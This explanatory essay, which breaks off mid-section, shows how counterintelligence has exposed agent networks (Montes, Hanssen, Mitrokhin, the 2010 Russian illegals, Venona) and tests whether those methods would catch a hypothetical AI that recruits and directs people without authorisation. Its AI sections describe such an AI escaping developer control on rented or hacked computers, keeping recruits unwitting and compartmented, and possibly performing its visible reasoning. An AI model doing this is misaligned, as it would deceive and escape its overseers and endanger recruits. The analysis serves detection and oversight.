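# How counterintelligence exposes recruited sources and agent networks, and whether it would find people working for an AI

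## Sources, handlers and the steps by which a network is exposed

Espionage is the secret gathering of information for someone with no right to it, usually a foreign state. A source is a person who secretly passes information to an outside party or does tasks for it. The handler directs the source, receives the results and arranges payment. Most handlers and their sources work for an intelligence organisation, called the sponsoring service. Several sources under one handler or one service make up an agent network. Counterintelligence is the work of finding, stopping or exploiting another party's spying.

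A recent British case has most of these parts. Between 2020 and 2023, six Bulgarians living in England spied for Russia on journalists, exiles, an embassy and an American base in Germany. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2025) traces the chain of command. The Russian services worked through an intermediary known as Rupert Ticz, whom prosecutors identify as Jan Marsalek, an Austrian who had fled Germany to avoid arrest for fraud. Marsalek sent instructions by message to Orlin Roussev in Great Yarmouth. Roussev set tasks for the other five, usually through Biser Dzhambazov, who also supervised them. Money came down the same chain. Marsalek paid Roussev in cryptocurrency, and although the court could not total the payments, they far exceeded what Roussev passed on. Dzhambazov received a little over €204,000 directly from Roussev, and Katrin Ivanova received at least €149,978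 in all. The other three received between about €12,000 and €28,000 each, part of it for expenses.

A source and handler also need a hidden way to exchange material. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), spied for Cuba from the mid-1980s until 2001. In *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant, and Search Warrants*, FBI special agent Stephen McCoy described how she and her handler kept in touch. The Cuban service read out strings of numbers on shortwave radio, and Montes typed them into a laptop, where a program on a disk turned them into Spanish text. She sent her reports back on encrypted disks. To send short signals, she called a pager from a pay phone and entered a code. One message from her handler mentions a person called only "E", to whom she was to give the disks. Using a go-between like this spares the source and handler the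 risk of meeting.

The single letter is a small example of compartmentation, limiting what each member knows so that one capture exposes few others. Roussev's group had little compartmentation. Its members travelled together and shared group chats, and The Independent reported that police pieced together all six of its operations from more than 100,000 Telegram messages on Roussev's phone.

### What counterintelligence is not

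The declassified CIA article *Counterintelligence for National Security* distinguishes security measures such as fences, locks, badges and clearances, which protect what somebody might want to steal, from counterintelligence, which produces knowledge about the people who want to steal it. When DIA staff reviewed Montes's clearance in 1997, they followed the procedure and noted no concern, but nobody learnt anything about Cuban intelligence from the review. Ehrman (2024), in *What Are We Talking About Now, When We Talk About Counterintelligence?*, also emphasises knowledge. He defines the field as the study of how foreign services are organised and behave, plus the use of what one learns, with catching spies as only one of its jobs.

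Counterintelligence differs in its aim from police work, which seeks to identify an offender and secure a conviction. The American legal definition in Executive Order 12333, reproduced in *Espionage Against America* (Major and Oleson, 2017), covers identifying, deceiving, exploiting, disrupting and protecting against foreign spying, but does not include the word "prosecute". Some counterintelligence knowledge could never be used in court because, according to *Counterintelligence for National Security*, too much time may have passed, the law may have a gap, a trial might expose an informant or a technique, or the spy may not yet have done enough to commit a crime. Such knowledge can still provide a lead for further inquiry or a reason to change security measures.

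### Four steps, and where cases stall

Counterintelligence normally exposes a source in four steps: it gets a lead that a source exists, identifies the person, gathers proof fit for a court, and decides whether to arrest, watch or turn them. The steps overlap, and a case can stall at any of them.

A lead can point to a spy without naming one. In 1985 and 1986 the CIA and the FBI lost Soviet sources on a scale they had never seen, which suggested a mole, meaning a source who works inside the opposing service or another trusted part of government. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, found that several analytical efforts then failed to establish the cause. *Treason 101*, a US government security briefing, lists four main ways spies come to notice: reports from American sources inside the foreign service, routine monitoring,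 tips from a friend or spouse, and the spy's own mistakes. It attributes about half of the arrests of Americans who held clearances to people inside or defecting from the foreign service, but that figure covers only spies who were caught.

Identifying a source can take years after investigators learn that one exists. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, caused part of the damage of the 1980s. After the arrest of another mole, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, in 1994, the FBI kept looking, decided that the remaining mole worked at the CIA, and investigated a CIA employee at length. Investigators also guessed that the unknown Cuban source who turned out to be Montes worked at the CIA. They had a good clue, because they knew something about the source's travel to the American naval base at Guantanamo. But the Air Mobility Command routinely destroyed the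 relevant records after six months, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005), and the search failed.

Montes was identified partly by luck. An official let slip that the FBI was hunting a Cuban spy, The Washington Times (2007) reported, and Scott Carmichael, a DIA counterintelligence officer, ran a database search that pointed to her. The FBI at first declined to investigate her because she was the government's most important analyst on Cuba. She had been under suspicion before, though accounts differ on when it began. The Washington Times (2003) dated the first doubts to 1994, while the inspector general describes a coworker's allegations, which a special agent could not substantiate after interviewing people about a meeting in February 1996. By 1998 the FBI had a profile of the spy but no name,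 although the DIA had earlier suspected Montes without finding evidence against her. The inspector general blamed the poor sharing of information on indifference, rivalry between agencies and personal hostility.

Proving the case against a suspect is a separate task from identifying one. On 25 May 2001 FBI agents entered Montes's Washington flat with court approval and copied her laptop's hard drive. From deleted text they recovered about eleven pages of her handler's instructions. They also found 150 five-digit groups that matched, in the same order, those a woman had read out in Spanish in a broadcast on 6 February 1999. The match is strong evidence because the two records were made independently, one off the air and the other on her laptop.

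Investigators who learn a source's name may still fail to make an arrest or secure a lasting conviction. Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for Soviet intelligence, went to the FBI in 1945 and named more than 80 people, 27 of them in government. The FBI told its British counterparts, including Kim Philby, who was himself a Soviet source and warned Moscow. Major and Oleson write that by the time the FBI investigated the people Bentley had named, none of them was actively spying. Judith Coplon, a Soviet source in the Justice Department, was convicted, but her conviction was overturned on a technicality. Theodore Hall, who gave away secrets of the plutonium bomb, was never arrested.

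Sometimes investigators get most of their proof after the arrest. The case against Roussev's group rested on Telegram messages, evidence of travel and finances, and equipment from the defendants' homes, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *How prosecutors brought a Russian spy ring operating in the UK to justice*. Police took 3,540 exhibits from Roussev's address alone, 1,650 of them digital.

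The last step is to decide whether to arrest the spies or keep watching them, and immediate arrest is not always the best option. Around 2000 the FBI learnt of several sets of Russian spies living in the United States as ordinary Americans. According to CBS News, the FBI bugged their homes and followed them for more than a decade before the arrests. The Department of Justice announced these in *Ten Alleged Secret Agents Arrested in the United States* (2010). Russia then took the spies back in exchange for American and British sources in Russian prisons. Ehrman considers the operation a stunning success.

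While investigators watch a source, the source goes on working and more people learn of the case. Both nearly caused harm in the Montes investigation. In late 2000 Terry Holstad, who ran the FBI's Cuba unit, told the bureau's liaison at the State Department, Robert Hanssen, about the case as a matter of routine. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that Hanssen later denied passing it on, and that Holstad does not believe him. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Montes was about to join a team with access to bombing targets in Afghanistan, and the DIA's director refused to wait any longer. FBI leaders wanted more time because they hoped she might lead them to others in the Cuban network, but agents arrested her on 21 September.

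The remaining option is to turn the source into a double agent, who pretends to serve one side while the other controls him. The Gestapo blackmailed William Sebold, a naturalised American, into spying, but he reported it to the FBI. He became the radio operator for German military intelligence in the United States, and the FBI arrested all 33 members of the network.

Officials may decide not to prosecute even when a case is ready for trial. Shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, American authorities arrested the head of a Japanese spy ring, and Japan threatened to arrest American officers there. The State Department asked the prosecutor to drop the case, and the spies went home.

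### Conditions, and a handler that is not human

Each method of exposing a source works only under certain conditions. A defector can identify a source only if someone in the sponsoring service knew the name, or knew enough to narrow the search. Payments expose a source when they are large or unusual relative to the person's known income. A wife can tip off the FBI only if she notices something and thinks it is wrong. The Guantanamo clue was sound, but it failed because the travel records had not survived by the time someone asked for them. Such failures are as useful as successes for learning what a method depends on. Once a condition is known, we can ask whether it would still hold with a different kind of handler, such as an AI.

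Here, an AI handler means an AI system that directs people towards ends its developers and operators did not authorise. The definition excludes an AI system that a spy service uses to write to its sources, because the service authorised the work and remains the sponsor. It also excludes the AI systems that already hire people for errands on a user's behalf. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) treats an AI system inside an intelligence agency as a trusted insider whose access and conduct an officer should keep under review. The AI in that paper is in the position of a source such as Hanssen or Montes, whereas an AI handler directs sources, as the officer in Havana did.

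It is unclear whether any agency would be responsible for countering an AI handler. Executive Order 12333 covers spying for foreign powers, organisations or persons, and for international terrorists. Read literally, that excludes an AI on a computer in Virginia that has stopped following its instructions and serves no one. Ehrman's phrase "foreign states and entities" is only slightly broader.

What recruits believe about their employer affects what investigators can learn. Some recruits know they serve an AI, so they have a secret to hide and can reveal it if caught. Others think they work for a human client or a state. They may behave just as furtively, but their confessions would send police looking for a criminal group or state operation that does not exist. The rest believe the job is ordinary and may talk about it openly, but neither they nor their listeners see anything to report.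 Recruits in the last two groups are unwitting, meaning that they do not know whom the work really serves. The Crown Prosecution Service said that every defendant from Roussev's team knew exactly who the spying was for.

Each route can be tested on the same hypothetical case, called the test network here. A single AI directs forty people and has reached all of them only online. Five know they are working for an AI, ten suspect a criminal or foreign client, and twenty-five believe they have an ordinary employer. These numbers are assumed, not estimated. If police arrest one member at random, the chance that this person can tell them about the AI is one in eight. If they arrest three at random, the chance that none of the three knows is still about two in three. Real arrests are not random, and the five who know may well be doing the riskiest work, which would make police more likely to arrest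 one of them.

The test network comes in two versions. In one, the AI runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can log whatever it writes to the forty. The developer can also do things to this handler that no service could do to a human one. Graves points out that an AI system can be paused, copied and interrogated, and that researchers can probe its internal workings. She also warns that a model's visible reasoning may be a performance, so a developer with all this access may still not know what the AI is doing.

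In the other version, the AI runs outside its developer's control, on computers that somebody rented or broke into. The developer may still have a copy of the model to study, but it would not have the AI's conversations with the forty recruits. Investigators would have to get their evidence from the recruits and their devices, the companies that carried the messages and payments, and the owners of the computers, if they can find them.

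## Informants and files from inside the sponsoring service

A clerk inside the sponsoring service can expose a source who has never made a mistake. The service needs some record of the people who work for it, if only to pay them and judge what they send, and somebody has to write, file and read that record. For a source to be exposed this way, a person or document inside the service must hold enough detail to identify the source, that person or document must be able to reach the other side, and the other side must recognise what it has received. None of this depends on how careful the source is, which is why *Treason 101* warns that even a very clever spy has no protection against it.

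A defector can report only what he learned before leaving and whatever material he took with him. His old service soon notices his absence and can warn the sources he knew about. An informant who stays in place can report new sources as the service recruits them, and the service has no reason to warn anyone. Copied or bought archives hold details that no single officer would remember, but they don't cover sources recruited after the last entry.

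The informant in place runs the greatest risk, partly because a mole in the service he reports to has a strong reason to betray him. In 1985 Robert Hanssen gave the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, the names of Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, two KGB officers who were then the FBI's most important Soviet sources. Aldrich Ames had already named them, and both men were executed. In his affidavit against Hanssen, FBI agent Stefan Pluta stated that Hanssen betrayed three such sources expressly to protect himself.

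### From a cover name to a person

In 1945, Igor Gouzenko enciphered telegrams for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. On 5 September he walked out with 109 documents, including telegrams between the embassy's intelligence chief and Moscow, and notes on the chief's sources. A newspaper and the Ministry of Justice sent him away. The Canadian police took him in only after men from the embassy broke into his flat.

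The telegrams referred to sources by cover names, but they also contained the practical details a handler needs. One set out how "Alek", a scientist in Canada about to take up a post at King's College London, should meet his new contact near the British Museum. Those details fitted the physicist Alan Nunn May, but getting proof took far longer than identifying him. British officers watched the meeting place and nobody came, but May confessed in February 1946, less than six months after Gouzenko left the embassy.

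Gouzenko also spoke of a Soviet source code-named "Elli" in British counterintelligence. He had learnt of Elli while working in Moscow and brought no document about the source, so investigators had no new job or planned meeting to check. Historians were still arguing over Elli's identity decades later.

Vasili Mitrokhin, who worked in the archive of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, brought out far more. From 1972 he was responsible for cataloguing its 300,000 files and moving them to a new headquarters outside Moscow. *The Spy in the Archive* (Ericson, 2025), a review of Gordon Corera's book of the same name, describes how he took notes for twelve years, hid them in his jacket, shoes and socks, and wrote them up at home without telling his wife or son. After the Soviet Union fell, he offered the notes to the CIA, which turned him away. The agency was then hunting for the mole who turned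 out to be Ames, and Ericson, a CIA officer writing under a pen name, finds the refusal almost inexplicable.

Mitrokhin then tried the British. On 24 March 1992 he walked into their embassy in a Baltic capital and came back in April with more than 2,000 typed pages in ten envelopes, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000). One volume listed hundreds of KGB sources and contacts in the United States by cover name, usually with enough detail to identify the person. The notes as a whole identified about 1,000 people, according to the New Statesman (2025).

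The notes could not have exposed Ames, because they ended in 1984 and he first approached the KGB in April 1985. Hanssen had spied earlier, from 1979 to 1981, but for the GRU, which kept its files elsewhere.

### Knowing a name and being able to use it

Melita Norwood, who appears in Mitrokhin's notes as HOLA, worked for a British metals research association and passed atomic secrets to Moscow. Britain's Security Service, MI5, suspected her before it saw Mitrokhin's notes. It raised doubts about her communist connections in 1945, and she lost her clearance in 1951. After a long investigation that began in 1965, MI5 concluded that she had been a spy in the 1940s, but it had no usable evidence. It did not interview her because its questions would have revealed knowledge that mattered to other inquiries.

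When the notes confirmed the suspicion in 1992, MI5 again held back for much the same reason. It wanted to follow leads to spies who might still be active, and an interview could have alerted them. In 1993 it decided that police action was inappropriate because of her age and the time that had passed, and then it lost track of the case for five years. In March 1999 MI5 asked the government's senior lawyers about a prosecution. They replied that the last opportunity had been in 1992, because after such a long delay a court would regard a trial as an abuse of process. The public learnt her name that September. The Intelligence and Security Committee said it was a serious failure not to consult the lawyers in 1993, and found that a member of MI5's staff had in effect made a decision that was the lawyers' to make.

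Mitrokhin had brought out his own notes, not the original KGB files, and MI5 judged that the notes alone would not be evidence in a British court. Investigators therefore had to treat each name as a lead and find independent proof.

The FBI managed this with Robert Lipka, who had worked in the 1960s at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The notes implicated him, and in 1993 his former wife reported him too. According to DVIDS's *Former Intelligence Analyst Arrested for Espionage (23 FEB 1996)*, an FBI agent then posed as a Russian intelligence officer and approached Lipka to "reestablish" contact. Lipka complained that the KGB had never paid him in full, took $10,000 from the FBI over the next few months, admitted passing information in the 1960s and offered documents that he still had. The FBI arrested him in 1996, 22 years after his last contact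 with Soviet intelligence. A leaked file can make such an approach more convincing by supplying details that only the old handlers should know.

Other cases took as long or longer. Ericson credits the notes with starting or reviving the investigation of George Trofimoff, an army reserve colonel whom the FBI arrested in June 2000, eight years after Mitrokhin walked into the embassy. The British Home Secretary told Parliament that the notes had also closed many unsolved investigations and cleared the names of some people under suspicion (Hansard, 1999).

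### A file on a source whom the KGB could not name

Hanssen never told the KGB who he was. He signed himself "Ramon Garcia", and his handlers called him "B". This seemed likely to protect him from a leak in Moscow, since nobody there had his name to sell.

According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the FBI's long investigation of the wrong man at the CIA had meanwhile led to a 70-page report asking the Justice Department whether it could prosecute him. Investigators had settled on him partly because his behaviour seemed suspicious. They had compared what they knew of the mole with the careers of possible suspects. Such a comparison can shorten a list of suspects, but an innocent person may also match what is known of the mole.

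In the autumn of 2000 the FBI looked for Russian intelligence veterans who might know more. It approached several, choosing them for their knowledge and their weaknesses, according to Time's *The FBI Spy*. It eventually bought the KGB's own material on the source, "B", for a price that the journalist David Wise later put at $7 million. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the material included a list of the roughly 6,000 pages "B" had handed over and some discussion of his promotions and assignments, with dates. It also included a tape of an August 1986 telephone call between "B" and a KGB officer, Aleksander Fefelov, and a piece of the black plastic rubbish bag in which "B" had wrapped documents. Accounts differ on whether the bag and the file came from the same person.

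Fingerprints and a voice can identify a source even if no one in Moscow knows his name. The FBI's laboratory found two fingerprints on the plastic and searched for them in the bureau's personnel records, where they matched Hanssen's. Colleagues recognised his voice on the tape. Both tests needed something to compare with, which the FBI had because the mole was its own employee. If "B" had worked for a company that took no fingerprints, the prints on the plastic might not have identified him.

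The FBI's *Robert Philip Hanssen Espionage Case* calls the original Russian documentation the turning point. After obtaining it, the bureau identified Hanssen in late 2000, gave him a new job at headquarters where it could watch him, and arrested him on 18 February 2001 just after he left a package for the Russians. The investigation of Hanssen himself lasted three months and followed a search for the mole that had gone on for most of the 1990s. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI put more effort and money into recruiting officers of hostile services who were likely to know about moles.

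### The informant in Moscow and the ten illegals

The arrests of June 2010 show what an informant in place can do over a decade. Most of the people the FBI had been watching were "illegals", a Russian term for officers or recruits who live abroad as private individuals, usually under false identities, with no visible tie to an embassy. The SVR, which took over the KGB's foreign work after 1991, trained them in codes, radio and false professions. It often paired them off in Russia to live abroad as married couples. Some had children, which made their cover more convincing.

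Colonel Alexander Poteyev was deputy head of the American section in the SVR directorate that ran illegals. He left Russia shortly before the arrests, and in 2011 a Moscow court convicted him in absentia of treason for betraying the network. The FBI's court papers do not name an informant, so the public evidence against Poteyev comes largely from Russia. The court had an interest in blaming a traitor, but his job and his flight fit what the FBI appears to have known.

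The FBI was watching part of the network by 14 January 2000, when its agents filmed Vicky Pelaez, a Peruvian-born American living in Yonkers, New York, taking a bag from a man in a South American park. She was the first member against whom the FBI gathered evidence, according to RANE's *The Dismantling of a Suspected Russian Intelligence Operation* (2010). By then the couple known as Richard and Cynthia Murphy had been in the United States since the mid-1990s, and the couple known as Donald Heathfield and Tracey Foley since 1999. Michael Zottoli and Patricia Mills, who lived in Seattle, came only in 2001 and 2003. If the FBI knew of Zottoli and Mills from Moscow, it may have been expecting them.

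#### Reading the messages

*Sealed Complaint* (Ricci, 2010), the FBI's sworn account of the case against nine of the eleven defendants, describes the surveillance. Besides bugging homes, the FBI had court orders to put cameras in hotel rooms and public places and to record phone calls and emails. It also secretly entered three of the homes.

On 27 July 2005 agents searched the Murphys' flat in Hoboken, New Jersey. They photographed a sheet of paper with the words "alt" and "control", the letter "e" and a string of 27 characters, and they copied a hard drive and a set of password-protected disks. The 27 characters opened a program on the disks that hides data inside images, a technique called steganography. The hard drive contained the addresses of websites that its user had visited, and those sites linked to others. Technicians downloaded ordinary-looking pictures from the sites and used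 the program to extract more than 100 text files from them.

The FBI could read these without breaking the SVR's encryption because it knew whose flat to enter, and someone there had written the password down. In Boston a year later, agents copied disks with traces of deleted messages, which technicians restored. Ricci believed they were drafts of texts that the couple had then hidden in pictures. A microphone in the house had already picked up Foley asking Heathfield about attaching message files to "four pictures".

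The SVR also sent coded bursts by shortwave radio. At least five times in 2003, the microphones in Yonkers picked up the irregular clicking of such a transmission being received. Agents found a suitable radio in the Seattle flat, along with notebooks containing columns of apparently random numbers.

Anna Chapman and Mikhail Semenko, whom prosecutors charged in a separate complaint, used a newer method. The source's laptop and a Russian official's laptop exchanged encrypted messages over a short-range wireless network. WBUR (2010) reported that no American espionage case had described the technique before. The source and the official did not have to speak or meet, but they had to be near each other at the same time, and the official was a declared diplomat at Russia's mission to the United Nations. RANE noted that Chapman's contacts with him were on Wednesdays, starting in January 2010.

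#### Money, arrests and the exchange

The agents received cash by several routes. In Queens in May 2004, an official from the Russian mission passed a bag of money to a man known as Christopher Metsos, who lived abroad and visited regularly. Metsos gave some to Richard Murphy, who handed it to Zottoli the following month. In June 2006 Zottoli dug up a package of money that Metsos had buried near Wurtsboro, New York. Pelaez and her husband, known as Juan Lazaro, collected their pay in South America. After the couple took a trip in 2003, the FBI heard them counting what Ricci took to be eight bags of $10,000 each.

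On Saturday 26 June 2010, FBI officers posing as Russian officials met Chapman in New York and Semenko in Washington. Both were having trouble with the wireless link. Chapman left her laptop with the officer for repair, and Semenko asked the officer he met to find out what was wrong, according to Computerworld's *Russian spy ring needed some serious IT help*. Chapman also accepted a false passport from the officer. She handed it to the police the next day, shortly before the FBI arrested her.

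The FBI arrested all ten that Sunday, in Montclair, Yonkers, Manhattan, Arlington and Boston. Arresting them on the same day left nobody time to warn the others or destroy evidence. Metsos was abroad. Police in Cyprus detained him, but he disappeared after a court released him on bail.

After a decade of surveillance, the Department of Justice charged all eleven with conspiring to act as unregistered agents of a foreign government, which carries at most five years in prison, and nine of them with conspiring to launder money. It did not charge any of them with espionage. The ten pleaded guilty on 8 July. The next day, in Vienna, the United States exchanged them for four men from Russian prisons, including Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer who had spied for Britain.

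### Why keeping members apart did not protect them

The SVR had partly separated the illegals from one another. Payments tied Metsos to Murphy and Murphy to Zottoli, but the Yonkers couple received their money separately, abroad, and Chapman and Semenko each had their own wireless contacts with Russian officials. If the FBI had caught Zottoli first, it could have followed the money back to Murphy and Metsos, but it would have had a harder time getting to Chapman.

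Headquarters was in contact with all of them because it had to supervise them. The Boston couple sent Moscow itemised accounts of their rent, petrol, lawyers' fees and gifts. In 2009 the Murphys argued with the SVR in encrypted messages over who should own their new house in Montclair, and headquarters replied that the director had personally decided the SVR would own it. An officer with access to such correspondence could find out where the family lived.

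Suppose a service runs forty sources in groups of four, and no source knows anyone outside their own group. A captured source can expose at most three others. An officer on the desk that supervises all ten groups can expose all forty, and splitting the groups further would not change that. Intelligence organisations try to divide this knowledge among their staff, but someone has to decide who gets paid and whether two sources' reports agree, and an informant in that position can expose sources across separate groups.

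A single defector can also expose a network of double agents. A Cuban officer who fled in 1987 revealed that dozens of the CIA's supposed Cuban sources were working for Havana.

### Developers' records in place of an archive

An AI handler has no colleagues who might inform on it out of disgust with the work or a need for money. If it divides the task among several AI agents, one of them could in principle report the others. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert the authorities to apparent fraud by the fictional company it was working for. This is weak evidence that an agent would report the others, because copies of a model that had turned against its developer might well share the same aims.

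The archive has a more promising equivalent in the AI's transcripts and notes. A language model usually doesn't store new facts in the model itself as it talks to people. What it has learnt about its forty recruits is in the text of the conversations and any notes it saves, which it has to reread whenever it resumes the work. A developer could therefore study a copy of the model to learn how the AI tends to behave, but would need the transcripts or notes to learn whom it has recruited. If the AI runs on the developer's computers, both may already be there, so nobody would have to smuggle them out.

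AI companies have used such records to expose human operators. In June 2025 OpenAI described an influence operation, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write social media comments. The operators had also asked it to draft a performance review describing how they ran the operation, and the accounts' behaviour online closely matched that description. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user connected with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese government. OpenAI's investigators found evidence on the open internet of some of the incidents those reports described. In both cases the company obtained something close to an internal file because the operators had typed it into ChatGPT.

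In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, and the AI did most of the work with occasional human direction. Over ten days Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected. It could reconstruct the stages of the attack because its records included Claude's actions. Of these cases, this is the closest to an AI handler, because the records covered an AI carrying out a long plan.

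The companies' reported successes are a biased sample because the reports leave out whatever the companies failed to notice. The companies also see only what happens on their own services. ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but a later status report suggested that the operators had gone ahead without it. OpenAI learnt about that campaign only because the user came back to ChatGPT.

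Another difference is that the investigators in the threat reports started from an account and tried to find out who was behind it. With an AI handler, the account may belong to a customer who gave the AI an innocent task, or to the developer's own staff. The customer's email address and payment details would then lead to someone who knows nothing about what the AI was doing. The evidence would be in what the AI wrote and did, which checks on customers' identities would not find.

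### Searching the records for the test network

Suppose police arrest one of the forty recruits in the version of the test network that runs on the developer's computers, and the developer has kept complete transcripts. Without the developer's help, the police learn of the AI only if the recruit is one of the five who know. With that help, they can learn of it from any of the forty, because even a recruit who thinks the employer is an ordinary one has messages on a phone. The developer can search its transcripts for the same words, find the AI that wrote them, and read what it wrote to the other thirty-nine, even though the recruits have never heard of one another.

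But someone must first think to ask the developer. The messages look to the police as if a person wrote them, and they may not point to a particular company. The developer could also scan its own transcripts for an AI that is giving people secret tasks, but it would have to find forty conversations among an enormous number, many of them about ordinary errands and legitimate jobs. Even when a record exists, nobody may look at it. The FBI's computer system could have shown that Hanssen was searching for his own name and address, but nobody ran the check.

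The record must also still exist. Under its standard policy in 2025, OpenAI kept text that passed through its developer interface for 30 days, and it had agreements with some customers to keep none. Such limits are reasonable because most of the text is private and unrelated to crime. But an investigation that begins with an arrest several months after the network started might recover records of only the last few weeks. The travel records in the Montes case had lasted six months before they were destroyed.

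When the AI runs on computers rented from a cloud company, the company knows which account rented them, how the customer paid and when data moved in and out. It does not normally read what is on the machines. With a court order it may be able to copy the disks, and if the AI's notes are on them, the police have the equivalent of an intelligence service's file on its agents. Police need to know which machines to copy before they can get that order, so the cloud company's records are most useful after investigators have identified the machines some other way.

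### When no such records exist

If an AI runs on privately owned or hacked computers, no hosting company will have transcripts of what it did. It still has to keep track of forty people's tasks, payments and cover stories over weeks or months. The model does not retain any of this by itself, so it probably keeps notes somewhere. Seizing the machine that holds them could expose the whole network at once, much as the KGB's material exposed Hanssen. But counterintelligence knew where the KGB was and could look for people who had worked there. It would not know where to find the AI's machine, and there would be no retired officers to approach.

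The closest equivalents to informants are the five recruits who know they work for an AI and anyone who looks after the computers. They could come forward out of fear, for a reward or because they have changed their minds, as officers of human services have done. But they would have much less to reveal than Poteyev did. A human service has to let some of its staff know about much of the network, because no one person can run all of it. The AI can supervise all the recruits itself and doesn't need to tell any of them about the others. One of the five could give police an account name, a payment and a series of messages, and perhaps the fact that an AI was behind them, but could not list the other thirty-nine recruits.

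## Reading a network's secret messages

An intercepted message can expose a source even if nobody chooses to inform. Someone must first have collected the message, and investigators must be able to read it, either because the sender made a mistake in encrypting it or because investigators control a device or service where it appears in plain text. The text must also contain enough detail to point to a person.

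The best-documented case is Venona, an American project that read parts of more than 2,900 Soviet telegrams from the 1940s. Soviet intelligence officers in the United States sent their urgent reports through commercial telegraph companies. The US Army began collecting these telegrams in 1939, though it couldn't read them (Benson and Warner 1996, *Venona*). Once the country was at war, the companies had to give the censors two copies of every international telegram, and the Army's codebreakers received one copy of any that were encrypted (Hatch 2022, *VENONA*). On 1 February 1943 the Army assigned Gene Grabeel, who had recently been a schoolteacher, and a young lieutenant to sort the telegrams. The head of the Army intelligence branch behind the project feared that Stalin might make a separate peace with Hitler, and he was looking for warning of that in Soviet diplomats' telegrams, not for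 spies.

### How the Soviet system worked, and how it failed

A Soviet clerk encrypted each message in two steps. He first used a codebook to replace each word or phrase with a four-digit number, called a code group. He then took a page of random digits, called the key, from a one-time pad and added those digits to the code groups. Moscow had the only other copy of the page and subtracted the same digits to recover the code groups.

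The clerk added each pair of digits separately and dropped any tens, so that 7 plus 5 made 2. If the code group was 3140 and the key was 5927, the clerk sent 8067. An eavesdropper could learn nothing from that number, because any code group could have produced it. With the key 0852, for instance, 8215 also becomes 8067. A one-time pad is therefore unbreakable as long as the key is random and nobody uses it twice.

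In early 1942 the KGB's printing centre duplicated more than 35,000 pages of key and bound them into pads for different users. Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a short NSA history, attributes this to pressure from the German advance on Moscow, though Benson and Warner treat the reason as unknown. The clerks who used the pads could not have noticed the duplication, because each used his own pad only once.

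Now suppose a clerk at the Soviet trade mission has the duplicate page and uses the same key, 5927, to hide the code group 8215. He sends 3132. An analyst with both telegrams can subtract one from the other, digit by digit and without borrowing:

- 8067 − 3132 = 5935 (the two telegrams as sent)
- 3140 − 8215 = 5935 (the two original code groups)

The results match because both clerks added the same key, so subtraction cancels it. The analyst still doesn't know either code group, but a correct guess at one now gives the other. If she guesses that the trade telegram has 8215 at this point, she adds 5935 and gets 3140 for the KGB telegram. A correct guess should produce groups that recur in other telegrams and make sense together, rather than a jumble. Real telegrams were harder to solve than this example, partly because the pads printed the key in five-digit groups.

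The trade mission's telegrams were unusually easy to guess. Most concerned American wartime supplies, and in 1945 Samuel Chew, a former professor of English, discovered that they listed goods and quantities in a regular order. The analysts wanted the key used to encipher the telegrams and had no interest in their contents.

### Finding the matching pages

Before subtracting anything, the analysts had to find pairs of telegrams that shared a page. In October 1943 they used machines to compare the first and last five groups of 10,000 trade telegrams, and found that some pairs had the same key. Benson (1995), in the NSA's internal history of the project, gives much of the credit to Lieutenant Richard Hallock, a scholar of ancient Near Eastern languages.

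The KGB made the next step easier from 1 May 1944, when its clerks began putting the first group of key from the page, unencrypted, at the start of each telegram so that the recipient would know which page to use. The analysts had meanwhile guessed the standard openings of many trade telegrams, subtracted them to work out the key at the top of each page, and indexed the results. That November Genevieve Feinstein suggested looking up the KGB's opening groups in the index, and within days her colleagues found several hundred pages that had been used for both trade and KGB telegrams.

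The KGB may have changed its procedure because Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt, had apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. The Americans were not close to doing so at the time. Benson and Warner think the change was cosmetic and meant to satisfy somebody senior in Moscow.

After removing the key, the analysts had only code groups and no copy of the codebook. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, rebuilt the book by studying which groups occurred together. He identified the groups for "spell" and "end spell", which clerks put around words that were not in the book. This let him recover the part of the book used to spell English names, as the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1946* (2023) explains. Early in 1947 the analysts had meanings for only 320 of the book's nearly 10,000 groups, and by April 1949 they had 4,144.

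On 20 December 1946 Gardner read part of a two-year-old telegram that listed leading scientists working on the atomic bomb. It was the first sign in the telegrams that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the project. A few months later he read two more that showed someone on the War Department's General Staff was passing secrets to Moscow.

### An uneven and late harvest

How much the analysts could read depended on which pads the clerks happened to use. NSA's *Venona Story* reports that the analysts could read 49 per cent of the KGB's telegrams from New York to Moscow in 1944, but only 15 per cent of those from 1943 and 1.8 per cent of those from 1942. They could read only 1.5 per cent of the KGB's telegrams from Washington in 1945, although by then Washington was sending twice as many as New York. A source mentioned only in Washington's 1945 telegrams was therefore fairly safe, however careless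 or important. Overall, Hatch estimates that the analysts had some success with about 2,000 of roughly 8,000 KGB telegrams and 500 of about 7,000 from military intelligence.

The codebreakers also read nearly all of the telegrams years late. By the time Gardner made his first breaks, the war was over and some of the sources had changed jobs. The Soviet Union learnt of the project from William Weisband, a Russian linguist who worked among the codebreakers, and from Kim Philby, who received summaries of the translations as Britain's liaison officer in Washington. Moscow could warn sources or help them flee, but it could do nothing about the telegrams the Army already held, and analysts kept working through them until 1980.

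### Identifying the people behind the cover names

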